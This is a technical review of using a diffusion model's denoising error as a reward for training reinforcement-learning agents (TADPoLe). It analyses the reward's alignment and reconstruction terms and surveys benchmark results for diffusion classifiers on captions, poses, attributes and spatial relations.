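With the prompt, the ideal denoiser assigns probability 1 to a clean frame of +1. It predicts noise of $(x_t - 0.6)/0.8$, which is 0 for the standing frame and −1.5 for the lying one. Without the prompt, its estimate of the clean frame is a weighted average of both poses, $\tanh(\alpha x_t/\sigma^2)$, or about ±0.51, which gives a noise prediction of about ±0.37.

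| | Standing frame | Lying frame |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional prediction | 0.368 | −0.368 |
| Conditional prediction | 0 | −1.5 |
| Alignment term | 0.135 | 1.28 |
| Reconstruction term | 0.135 | −2.11 |
| Reward with TADPoLe's weights and symlog | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Reward if both terms were 1,000 times smaller | 0.27 | 0.92 |

The alignment term is more than nine times larger for the wrong frame, because the prompt contradicts the denoiser's input image and so changes the prediction a lot. The reconstruction term has the right sign in both cases. The full reward is still higher for the standing frame, because symlog compresses the large alignment terms enough for the reconstruction term to determine which frame gets the higher reward.

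This rescue depends on the size of the terms. In practice the reward stays roughly between 0 and 1, and an alignment term of 0.0009, far below the values in the example, already adds about 1. Real terms would be this small if, for instance, the average covers thousands of latent entries and the prompt hardly affects most of them. Symlog compresses such small terms much less, so the heavier weight on alignment matters more, and the lying frame wins by 0.92 to 0.27 (last row of the table).

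*Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that explains the pattern. Dividing $-d$ by $\sigma_t$ gives the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, the log-probability that an implicit classifier assigns to the prompt. The alignment term therefore measures how steeply this log-probability changes at the noisy frame, whether the probability is high or low. In the two-pose example, if $q$ is the probability that the noisy frame shows a standing figure, the alignment term is $2.25\,(1-q)^2$, which shrinks towards zero as the match becomes certain. Averaged over noise samples, the term is larger for the lying frame at every noise level.

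The ranking can reverse, even for an ideal denoiser, when the pose is rare and captions are unreliable. Suppose only one training picture in a thousand shows a standing figure, and one in ten pictures captioned "standing" shows a lying one. With everything else unchanged, the alignment term is 2.08 for the standing frame and 1.25 for the lying frame. Without the prompt, the denoiser's estimate is now a lying figure for almost any noisy frame, so the prompt reverses the estimate on the standing frame. The prompt has less effect on the lying frame because captions are sometimes wrong and the visible evidence counts against a standing figure. The reconstruction terms, 2.23 and −1.25, again have the right signs.

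### Whether real networks behave this way

Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a network does "extra work" under the prompt when it detects matching features in the frame, and less otherwise. The example with rare poses and unreliable captions fits this hypothesis, but the example with equally common poses and correct captions shows the opposite. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for the splits than for standing, which is common in photographs.

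A real network might also follow the hypothesis because it has learned little about mismatches. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, point out that standard training pairs images only with their own captions. Under heavy noise, a lying figure can resemble a noisy standing one, so training still covers the mismatch to some extent. Under lighter noise, the loss doesn't constrain what the network predicts for a clearly lying figure with the prompt "standing", and the network might ignore the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a small add-on with both matching and mismatched captions, so that wrong captions would make the noise prediction worse. The add-on improved several measures of how well generated images match their prompts, which suggests that ordinary training leaves the difference in error between right and wrong captions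 smaller than it could be.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is a test by Kong and colleagues, who used the alignment term, summed over noise levels, to choose between a correct caption and one with its parts in the wrong order. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method was right for 69.1% of captions about relations between objects, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method based on raw conditional error scored 50.0%. In the version of the two-pose example with correct captions, using the alignment term would lead to the wrong caption, so the real network clearly differs from the example. But the test keeps the image fixed and changes the caption, and TADPoLe does the reverse.

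Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, compared images under a fixed prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts and ranked them by a scaled alignment term. They then took the first, middle and last image in each ranking and compared their order with the orders given by two established scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.4 with a score based on answering questions about the image and 0.68 with a model of human preferences. In a survey of 46 people, the top image by the alignment term was among those chosen in 69.1% of cases, against 73.5% and 52.2% for the two other scores. All of these images were generated from the prompt itself, and for such images theory already predicts that the alignment term will behave like the reconstruction term on average. The comparison therefore doesn't cover images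 that came from elsewhere, such as a humanoid lying on its face under the prompt "a person standing".

A prompt can also strongly change the prediction, and so make the alignment term large, when the picture has no recognisable features that match it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the length of $d$ while Stable Diffusion generated images, to find prompts that make it reproduce a training image. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, and with a single generation per prompt, the length was larger for a memorised prompt than for an ordinary one about 96% of the time. This doesn't show that TADPoLe ranks frames wrongly, since its prompt stays fixed and it uses less noise.

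The pictures of the collapsed dog also fit the hypothesis poorly, because Stable Diffusion tended to redraw the dog upright, much as the ideal denoiser turns a lying figure into a standing one. Perhaps the network recognised only a dog and changed the image more for that reason, but then the alignment term would be tracking the noun in the prompt. The pictures are indirect evidence because each results from many denoising steps, in which small changes add up, while the reward uses a single prediction.

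A researcher could test this directly, without reinforcement learning, by rendering a few hundred frames each of a humanoid standing, kneeling and lying, all from the same camera, and scoring them under "a person standing". Averaging each term separately over many noise samples at levels 400 to 500 would show whether the alignment term is larger for the standing frames. The noise-level plots from Luo and colleagues show only the combined reward, and their comparison of weights always keeps both terms, so neither isolates the effect of one term. Training one agent on each term alone would show which one produces the learned poses.

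### What a single frame leaves out

Even with an ideal denoiser, all noise levels and unlimited samples, the score would depend on only one frame. Without discounting, an episode's return is the sum of its frame scores in any order, so a video of someone sitting down gets the same return as the same video played backwards. Discounting gives early frames slightly more weight, but that weight doesn't depend on whether the movement went the right way. Video-TADPoLe does take order into account within its window of frames, but rearranging whole stretches much longer than the window would still change the return very little.

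A frame also doesn't show what caused the scene in it. A closed door looks the same whether the robot closed it, the wind did, or it was never open. The prompt "a robot arm closing a door" favours frames with an arm near the door, so an agent could learn to hold its arm beside a door that was closed from the start.

The camera image also may not show whether the task is done. A firm grip on a cup may look the same as fingers barely touching it, and a latched drawer may look the same as one that stopped a millimetre short. The policy could act on such differences, but the reward does not encourage it to, and a better diffusion model would not change that.

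Many task prompts also describe an action in progress. "Closing a door" arguably fits a frame of an arm pushing a half-closed door better than a frame of an arm resting beside a closed one. If the first kind of frame scores 0.8 and the second 0.6, an agent that keeps the door half closed for 100 steps earns 80 points. An agent that closes the door after 20 steps earns only 64 over the same period, 16 before the door is closed and 48 after. Changing the prompt to "a closed door" would remove the incentive to stall, but then the score would no longer depend on whether the robot did anything.

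## Tests on still images: choosing a caption and choosing an image

Theory describes an ideal denoiser, so only experiments can show how well a real network's denoising errors separate matching images and captions from mismatched ones. The simplest experiments use photographs with known labels. An agent in training searches for frames that score highly and may find some that merely fool the network. These tests involve no such search because the photographs are fixed, so a wrong answer is a weakness of the score itself. Most early tests compare captions for the same image, but a reward has to compare images for the same caption, which is harder for a diffusion model.

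### Choosing a caption

Li and colleagues call their method Diffusion Classifier. To label a photograph of a pet, it uses one caption per breed, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". It draws a noise level and a noise sample, adds the noise to the photograph, and runs Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the result once for each caption. After $N$ rounds with new noise, it picks the caption with the lowest average error:

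$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_j}, t_j, y_i) - \epsilon_j \rVert^2.$$

All captions share the same noisy pictures, which makes the comparison far more precise. If $A$ and $B$ are the errors of two captions in one round, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

The covariance is zero when each caption gets separate noise. It is large when the captions share noise, because noise that is hard to predict under one caption is usually hard to predict under the other. This explains why Li and colleagues found the difference between two captions' errors much steadier than the errors themselves. Clark and Jaini developed nearly the same classifier at the same time in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023). They found that sharing noise cut the number of samples needed by a factor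 of about 100.

Both teams also drop unlikely captions early. For 37 pet breeds, Li and colleagues try each caption 25 times, keep the best five, and try each of those 225 more times. Clark and Jaini score each caption at least 20 times and then remove those that a paired t-test rules out, which cuts the computation by another factor of 8 to 10. Classification is still slow. Li and colleagues report 18 seconds for a pet photograph on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, takes about 1,000 seconds and 100,000 noise predictions. When CLIP first narrows the list to 20 captions, the time falls to 150 seconds and accuracy rises from 61.4% to 62.6%.

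The table compares Diffusion Classifier with an early CLIP network and with a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Diffusion Classifier | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 43.4 | 40.0 | 69.2 |
| Pets | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
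| Flowers | 66.3 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| Food | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 gets its text vectors from the same OpenCLIP model, so a weaker text encoder can't explain the gap between the first and last columns. But the networks differ in training data and design, and Li and colleagues caution against a strict comparison.

The results for TADPoLe's version of the score would be a little lower. Li and colleagues chose between squared and absolute error for each dataset. With squared error, which TADPoLe uses, accuracy on Flowers drops to 62.2%, below the early CLIP network. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version in TADPoLe, also does worse than 2.0, with 58.4% on ImageNet and 38.3% on ObjectNet. One suggested cause is that a looser content filter added many pictures of people to 2.1's training set, so objects made up a smaller share of it. The added pictures might help with human poses,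 but these datasets contain mostly objects.

The classifier correctly distinguished Birman cats from Ragdoll cats only 45% of the time, and Stable Diffusion also drew nearly the same cat for both names. Fine-tuning on 175 pictures of the two breeds raised the accuracy to 85%. A reward based on denoising error would presumably also be poor at distinguishing two poses that the diffusion model draws alike.

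### Noise levels, texture and shape

When Li and colleagues classified pets using one noise level, accuracy peaked near level 500, which fits TADPoLe's range of 400 to 500. With more samples, spreading them evenly over all levels worked best, while repeating a few levels, such as 475, 500 and 525, improved accuracy much less. They suspect that using so few levels biases the likelihood estimate. A middle level is thus a sensible choice for a single sample, but additional samples are better spread across all levels than taken from the same narrow band.

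Clark and Jaini weighted the levels instead. They first divided the noise scale into 20 bins and learned a weight for each from labelled pictures. To avoid needing labels, they then looked for a simple formula with a similar shape. The formula multiplies the squared error in the predicted clean image by $e^{-7t}$ in their main text and $e^{-6t}$ in the appendix, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. It gives the lightest noise less influence than treating all noise-prediction errors equally would. On Caltech101, a set of about 100 object categories, this raised the accuracy of Google's text-to-image model Imagen from 56.1% to 68.9%. Stable Diffusion's accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 73.0%, so the choice of weights seems to matter less for the kind of model that TADPoLe uses.

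Image sharpness affects Stable Diffusion much more. In Clark and Jaini's tests, its accuracy on ImageNet was 61.9%, but fell to 34.6% when they shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and to 15.5% at 32 by 32. They point out that the model was trained only on high-resolution images. A reward could weaken in a similar way if the agent fills only a small part of the frame or is rendered coarsely.

Imagen generates a small picture and then enlarges it with separate networks that receive the small picture as an extra input. The small-picture network reached 62.7% on ImageNet, but the first enlarging network reached only 16.1%. The enlarging network relied little on its prompt and could denoise well under any caption, because the small picture already contained most of the information. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in Video-TADPoLe, where they explain the heavier noise by saying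 that neighbouring frames leak information to one another.

The most encouraging finding for rewards is that two diffusion models identified objects by shape more often than CLIP did. Clark and Jaini tested them on Cue-Conflict, a dataset of altered photographs such as a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, while many image classifiers label the picture "elephant". Imagen named the shape correctly for 84.4% of the pictures and Stable Diffusion for 72.5%, against 51.6% for CLIP. A simulated humanoid has the outline of a person without realistic skin or clothes, so a score that depends on outline has an advantage there. However, "shape" in this test means the kind of object. A kneeling person and a standing person both count as a person, so the test doesn't measure whether the score distinguishes them.

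### Choosing a picture

In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) reversed the task, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 to choose which of several pictures matched a caption. Choosing the picture with the lowest conditional error was about as accurate as guessing at random.

Choosing the image with the lowest denoising error can match a caption to the wrong image. In an example with two similar photographs from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned scenes with people, the caption belongs to the first photograph, but the network's error under that caption is lower on the second because the second is easier to denoise, whatever the text. Compared with using no caption, the caption clearly reduces the error on the first photograph but makes little difference on the second. With invented numbers, the error might fall from 0.20 to 0.18 on the first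 and stay at 0.15 on the second. Choosing the lowest error would then select the second photograph, while choosing the largest improvement from the caption would select the first.

A picture's general difficulty cancels out when captions compete over the same picture, but not when pictures compete over the same caption. Krojer and colleagues therefore subtract the unconditional error and choose

$$\arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_u - \epsilon \rVert^2\right].$$

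The expression in brackets is the negative of TADPoLe's reconstruction term, so the picture with the lowest value has the highest expected reconstruction term. Luo and colleagues don't cite this work.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the subtraction, with 250 noise samples for each picture-caption pair. In the SVO dataset, the two pictures differ in the subject, verb or object of a short sentence. Each ImageCoDe example has ten very similar pictures and a long, indirect description of one of them.

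| Task | Guessing | Raw error | After subtraction | CLIP RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, 10 pictures | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
| SVO, subject differs | 50 | 55.0 | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| SVO, verb differs | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| SVO, object differs | 50 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| ImageCoDe, separate photographs | 10 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| ImageCoDe, video frames | 10 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 23.5 |

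Raw error also fails systematically. Winoground, a test of word order, gives credit only when the right picture is chosen for each of two captions, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Choosing by raw error achieved it 0.25% of the time, as one would expect if the same picture nearly always had the lower error under both captions. This supports the earlier concern that raw error would reward an agent for an easy view, whatever the prompt.

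The verb task is the closest of these to a reward for poses, since one of its pairs shows a person standing at a window and a person sitting at one. An accuracy of 77.3% means that the reconstruction term contains information about what people are doing, although using it to choose a picture gives the wrong one in almost a quarter of cases. The result for video frames is less encouraging for training agents, because an agent's frames also differ only slightly from one to the next. CLIP does little better on the video frames, so the descriptions may be part of the problem.

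These tests support only one part of TADPoLe's reward. They don't use the alignment term, which has ten times the weight, so they don't show whether that term is larger for the right picture. They also check only whether the right picture gets the best score. An agent that starts on the floor needs a higher reward for half kneeling than for lying down, and a score could rank finished poses correctly without ranking intermediate ones correctly.

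A newer image generator isn't necessarily better at matching captions to images. Stable Diffusion XL scored lower than the older version 2.1 on everything except three subtasks about attributes, relations and word order, although Krojer and colleagues had expected it to do better. It also gave two pictures exactly the same top score far more often. They could not explain this, but they suggest that a model that is better at generating pictures from scratch may not always be more sensitive to a new prompt when it starts from a partly noised picture.

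### One noise sample instead of hundreds

Krojer and colleagues repeated their tests with 10 noise samples instead of 250 to save time. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.1% on Flickr30K pictures and from 77.3% to 71.2% on SVO verbs. In a separate check on choosing captions, accuracy stopped improving at around 100 samples, whereas TADPoLe uses one sample per frame.

The best figures for a single noise sample come from caption choice. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, report that Stable Diffusion 2.0 identified 40% of pet breeds with one random noise sample at level 500, compared with 86% to 87% for Li and colleagues' staged procedure on the same model. On CIFAR-10, using five noise levels instead of one raised accuracy by about 23 points. They attribute the instability to differences in what the noise covers. A caption can help only where the noise has destroyed something related to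 it, and a given sample may damage the background more than the animal. For a kneeling humanoid, the prompt would presumably be less useful with a sample that leaves the legs fairly clear than with one that hides them.

Their remedy is to learn the noise by adjusting a noise pattern, and a small network that adapts it to each picture, until the classifier does well on a few labelled examples. With 16 examples per category, this reached 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 25.9% for averaging five random samples, which took about four times as much computation. Noise learned on ImageNet also beat the five-sample average on six of eight other datasets. The type of model matters even more. A flow-matching version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 70.2% on CIFAR-10 with a single random sample, compared with 47.3% for the original.

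Most other recent work still uses many samples. The 2025 appendix to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes using 100 samples per category and, on one dataset, 400 more for the best five. Its models are trained on the task's own categories. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) proposes a separate window of noise levels for each category, which would be hard to find for a new pose. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) use 50 noise levels per caption without pruning. For questions about attributes such as colour and shape, they use only levels 800 to 999, far above TADPoLe's range, so the best levels probably depend on what the prompt describes.

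Accuracy has improved only modestly. When Fathi and colleagues asked about an attribute of a single object, Stable Diffusion 2 did worse than OpenCLIP in four of seven categories, equally well in two and better in one. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) fine-tunes the diffusion model without extra images. This raises accuracy by about 2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and by 1.2 on a small version of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but lowers it on two datasets whose pictures often contain several objects.

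Using hundreds of samples per frame would be too slow for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' ImageNet figures imply about 100 noise predictions per second. At that rate, making two predictions for each of a humanoid's two million steps takes about 11 hours. With 250 samples per step, the predictions would take almost 116 days.

TADPoLe draws new noise at each of an episode's 300 steps, so an episode still contains many samples. Suppose that kneeling scores 0.05 higher than crouching on average, and that the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). If the errors follow a bell curve, one sample of each pose ranks kneeling higher only 57% of the time. If an agent holds each pose for 200 steps, the average scores rank kneeling higher more than 99% of the time. For steady poses, the return of an episode can therefore be about as reliable as a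 classifier's score, at least with respect to random noise.

Averaging helps less with brief moments. If each pose in the example lasts only 10 steps, the averages are right 71% of the time, and the learner has to combine evidence from many episodes. TD-MPC's reward network does this to some extent, but the planner then searches for the action sequences with the highest predictions. Early in training, when the network has been trained on few samples of a pose, some of those predictions will be high by chance.

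Averaging also can't correct an error that is the same in every sample. If Stable Diffusion misreads the simulator's humanoid, or if the alignment term is larger for the wrong pose, more samples only make the wrong ranking more certain. More samples also won't capture features that don't affect the prediction at levels 400 to 500.

Using the same noise for every frame would make the reward repeatable and might cancel some of the variation between similar frames. *Frequency-Enhanced Diffusion Models* (2026) uses one fixed noise sample at one fixed level to recognise actions from recorded skeletons, with a model trained on skeleton data. Those recordings can't adapt to the classifier, but an agent could learn poses that happen to suit one noise pattern. New noise at every step means the agent has to score well across many patterns.

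## Tests on still images: attributes, relations, counting and background

The prompt "a mug to the left of a coffee machine" names two objects and their arrangement. If a score depends only on whether both objects are in the frame, an agent gains nothing by moving the mug to the correct side. Since 2023, researchers have tested diffusion classifiers on such distinctions, mostly by having them choose a caption for a picture. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which is closely related to the 2.1 version used in TADPoLe, often matches colours to the right objects but does little better than chance at telling left from right.

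### Word order and coloured blocks

Winoground, the word-order test mentioned above, has 400 examples. Each consists of two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". If $s(C_i, I_j)$ is the score of caption $i$ on image $j$, an example counts towards the text score when each image gets its own caption:

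$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad \text{and} \quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1).$$

A model that guesses passes a quarter of the examples. The image score keeps the caption fixed instead and has the same chance level. The group score requires all four comparisons to be right, so both matching pairs must score higher than both mismatched ones. Random scores meet this condition in one case out of six, or 16.7%.

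Li and colleagues reported an average text score of 38.5% for Diffusion Classifier, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 89.5% for people. Diffusion Classifier scored 46.1% when the captions swapped noun phrases, but only 29.2% when they swapped verbs, adjectives or prepositions, which is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that it could be luck. It scored highest, 80.8%, when the captions swapped both kinds of words, but there are only 26 such examples.

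A reward has to compare images, and results on that task are worse. Even after subtracting the unconditional error, Krojer and colleagues got an image score of only 10.2%, far below chance. This is probably because both captions contain the same words. If those words help the network more on one photograph than on the other, that photograph tends to score better under both captions. CLIP has the same problem, with an image score of 13.8%.

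*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) cites the objection that Winoground requires common sense and knowledge of the world as well as attention to word order. Simple rendered scenes avoid this problem. Clark and Jaini used the software behind the CLEVR dataset to render pictures of two blocks with different shapes, and wrote 1,000 two-way questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when both captions describe both blocks, as in "a small sphere and a large cube" and "a large sphere and a small cube". Guessing gives 50%.

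| The captions swap | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of the two shapes | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Sizes of the two shapes | 99 | 63 | 52 |
| Positions of the two shapes | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| Positions of the two colours | 72 | 53 | 49 |

Stable Diffusion could usually identify which block had which colour, but not which block was on the left. Imagen's advantage may come partly from its text encoder, which was trained on ordinary text and not just captions. When the captions described only one block ("a yellow sphere" or "a gray sphere"), both diffusion models fell to between 59% and 73% on colour and shape, and to about chance on everything else. Imagen often chose the colour of the larger block. Clark and Jaini suggest that under heavy noise, a caption that gives the colour of a large area helps the network even if it assigns that colour to the wrong shape.

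### Ten benchmarks and three versions of Stable Diffusion

These early results covered few tasks. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-m on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Version 3-m is a medium-sized flow-matching model and by far the best of the three at generating complex scenes. They converted its velocity predictions into noise predictions so that the usual classifier would work, and used 30 evenly spaced noise levels for every model.

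Diffusion models did not generally beat CLIP at these tasks, and better generators did not generally do better, though the researchers had expected both. The diffusion models did better than CLIP on position, about as well on complicated attribute questions, and worse on recognising objects and counting. Average accuracy was 39% for version 3-m and 43% for the earlier versions. The table gives some of the results in percent. VisMin uses pairs of images that differ in one detail and counts correct answers as Winoground's text score does. What'sUp B shows one household object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another.

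| Task | Guessing | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisMin, object | 25 | 80 | 46 | 91 |
| VisMin, attribute | 25 | 70 | 57 | 82 |
| VisMin, counting | 25 | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| VisMin, position | 25 | 13 | 44 | 9 |
| What'sUp B | 25 | 28 | 37 | 27 |
| CLEVR, position | 50 | 51 | 59 | 52 |
| CLEVR, colours of two shapes | 50 | 81 | 57 | 52 |

Version 3-m has the best scores on position, but it still picks the wrong arrangement almost two times out of three on What'sUp B, where it scores 37%. Version 2.0 is at chance on What'sUp B and CLEVR. It falls below chance on VisMin, which can happen when a classifier picks the same caption for both images. The study also includes three small sets of video frames showing actions. On two of them, no diffusion or CLIP model scored above 30%, and guessing would give 25%.

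Pearson and colleagues tested left and right more closely, again with rendered blocks. For each picture, the classifier chose among five captions: the true one, two random ones, and two that named the correct shapes in the wrong arrangement. On 400 pictures, Diffusion Classifier was right 24.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A classifier that recognised both shapes and then guessed the arrangement would have been right about a third of the time. Without the two misleading captions, Diffusion Classifier scored 65% among three options, so it recognised the shapes to some extent.

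Fine-tuning on 20 to 40 pictures per caption raised the five-way figure only to 38%. The fine-tuned model also drew a cylinder to the left of a cone whether the prompt asked for left or right. Part of the problem may lie in the text encoder. In CLIP's text space, the nearest neighbours of "cube left sphere" are the three other captions with the same two shapes. If a denoising network receives nearly the same vectors for "left" and "right", its predictions will be nearly the same too. Relations are also difficult for the image generator. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that omitting more combinations from training made the missing ones harder to generate, and that this effect was larger for spatial relations than for counts or attributes.

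The network does contain some information about position. Jeong and colleagues also tried Discffusion, which scores captions by the network's attention maps instead of its noise error. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised accuracy on CLEVR positions from 49% to 70%, though it lowered accuracy on the other What'sUp subset from 28% to 23%. The squared error is summed over the whole picture, so it may obscure information that is still present in the attention maps.

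### Pictures the model drew itself

Version 3-m can draw a laptop to the left of a cow, yet it does poorly as a classifier. Jeong and colleagues suspected a domain gap, meaning that the benchmark pictures differ from those the model handles best. To test this, they built Self-Bench from pictures the models had generated. They took prompts from GenEval, a test for image generators, and had each version of Stable Diffusion draw four pictures per prompt. Three people checked every picture and kept only those that all three accepted for the "Correct" set. The classifier had to pick out the original prompt from alternatives, for example "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" from the same sentence with "right of", "above" and "below".

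The table shows the results for position in the Correct set, in percent. Guessing gives 25%.

| Pictures drawn by | Number of pictures | Scored by SD 1.5 | Scored by SD 2.0 | Scored by SD 3-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 6 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| SD 2.0 | 19 | 26 | 84 | 42 |
| SD 3-m | 113 | 30 | 34 | 89 |

Version 3-m was right 89% of the time on its own pictures and much less often on pictures from its predecessors. Its accuracy also dropped on other tasks. When the prompt named two objects, for example, it fell from 98% on its own pictures to 57% and 63% on the others. Version 2.0's accuracy on that task fell only from 98% on its own pictures to 92% on those from version 3-m, but its accuracy on position fell to 34%. A change of style therefore seems to reduce accuracy less for recognising objects than for recognising where they are.

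The samples for left and right are very small. Version 2.0 identified the relation in 1 of the 18 acceptable pictures that version 3-m drew for "left of" prompts, and in 6 of the 15 for "right of". Version 2.0 produced only four acceptable pictures for the two relations together, too few to show whether it can tell left from right even in its own style.

When models classified pictures they had generated themselves, their classification accuracy correlated with their generation accuracy (0.77). Jeong and colleagues conclude that better generators can be better classifiers, but only on the kinds of pictures they can generate. This is plausible, but the test favours the generating model in two ways. The Correct set contains only prompts that the model followed successfully, so it leaves out most of the prompts that the model handles badly. The pictures were also generated with strong classifier-free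 guidance, so a high score could come partly from exaggerated features that the same network associates with the prompt, and not from a familiar style. Jeong and colleagues do rule out the simplest concern, that classifiers just pick the prompt used to generate the picture, because accuracy was higher on the Correct set than on all pictures, including failed ones.

It is also hard to predict which pictures are out of domain. Li and colleagues calculated how many test images would have passed the filters for Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data. Only 0.9% of the pet photographs would have passed (most failed because of low resolution), yet the classifier identified breeds with 87.3% accuracy. Of the aircraft photographs, 94.4% would have passed, but accuracy was 26.4%. The comparison is rough because aircraft models are hard to tell apart, but it shows that passing the filters does not reliably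 predict accuracy.

### Learning which noise levels to trust

Jeong and colleagues recovered much of version 3-m's lost accuracy without retraining it. They replaced the equal weighting of noise levels with a weight for each level, learned from labelled examples. Clark and Jaini had done the same for groups of levels. Jeong and colleagues computed the errors once and adjusted the weights to make the correct captions more probable. With few labelled examples, 100 separate weights would overfit, so they required the weights to follow a cubic curve. They fitted this curve to 5% of each dataset and used another 5% for validation.

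Version 3-m rose from 63% to 98% on CLEVR's colour-binding task. The network had evidently contained the relevant information about colours, and equal weighting had hidden it. Version 3-m also rose from 30% to 42% on the first What'sUp subset and gained 16 points on CLEVR positions. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 gained at most 9 points on any of seven tasks and sometimes lost a few.

The difference arises because version 3-m is useless at many noise levels. When it scored pictures from version 2.0, its accuracy on some tasks was zero at more than half of the levels. Very light and very heavy noise were uninformative, as in the tests behind TADPoLe's noise range. When the model denoised a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear, it made changes that both fitted the caption and kept the picture's structure only at noise levels between about 0.73 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1.

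Jeong and colleagues found no good substitute for the labelled examples. Using only the heavier half of the noise scale gave 59% accuracy on CLEVR colours, slightly worse than equal weighting. Clark and Jaini's formula, which favours light noise, raised accuracy on the same task from 60% to 75% in another run, but lowered it on What'sUp B from 40% to 29%. Jeong and colleagues also tried to adapt version 3-m to the look of each dataset by adding a learned style word to the prompt, which changed accuracy by 3 points or less.

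TADPoLe uses only noise levels 400 to 500, which gives levels inside that band a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. This choice may do little harm with a Stable Diffusion 2 model. But anyone who switches to a newer generator will probably have to search for suitable levels again, using examples with known answers. The policy-discrimination test described earlier is a small version of such a search.

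### Mixed-up attributes, large objects and backgrounds

Accuracy figures don't show which parts of a picture determine a classifier's answer. Fathi and colleagues studied this in July 2026 with ASOB-Bench, which compares Stable Diffusion 2 with the OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. In one group of tests, two objects stand side by side and the caption describes one of them, as in "an orange carrot and another object". The table shows how often, in percent, each classifier chose the correct attribute and how often it chose the other object's.

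| Attribute | Correct, SD 2 | Correct, OpenCLIP | Other object's, SD 2 | Other object's, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, natural | 21.2 | 11.2 | 64.0 | 86.7 |
| Colour, unnatural | 61.5 | 61.9 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
| Shape | 55.4 | 38.2 | 44.6 | 61.9 |
| Size | 53.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 66.2 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 25.8 | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| Characteristic part | 11.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 60.2 |
| Material | 7.9 | 25.9 | 15.6 | 44.5 |

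Stable Diffusion mixed up the two objects less often than OpenCLIP in every row. Fathi and colleagues correctly conclude that it is less biased, but the advantage is smaller than that suggests. For shape, size and temperature, the correct and mixed-up answers add up to 100%, so Stable Diffusion was close to chance while OpenCLIP was usually wrong. For materials, Stable Diffusion gave fewer mixed-up answers but also fewer correct ones, although the paper's text says it was correct more often in every category.

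To see where the errors arise, Fathi and colleagues made heatmaps by removing noise in a single step under a caption, turning the result back into pixels and subtracting the original picture. Bright areas mark what the network would change to make the picture fit the caption. With an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant, the brightest area was the eggplant, even when the caption described the carrot. The word "carrot" already implies orange, so the network tends to apply the colour word to the other object. When the carrot had an unusual colour, the brightest area was the carrot.

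Another test ran the full denoising process on a picture of a square table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", the clock took on squared shapes while the table hardly changed. On natural pictures, the errors fell mainly on the wrong object at noise levels of about 600 and above. TADPoLe uses less noise than that, which may reduce the problem.

The size test uses pictures of two to five objects, one of them clearly larger than the rest. The classifier has to reject a caption that gets one object wrong. In the easy version, the correct caption names the largest object first and the false caption changes that object. In the hard version, the correct caption names the largest object last and the false caption changes a smaller one. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 58.5% between the two versions, and OpenCLIP's from 99.7% to 76.8%.

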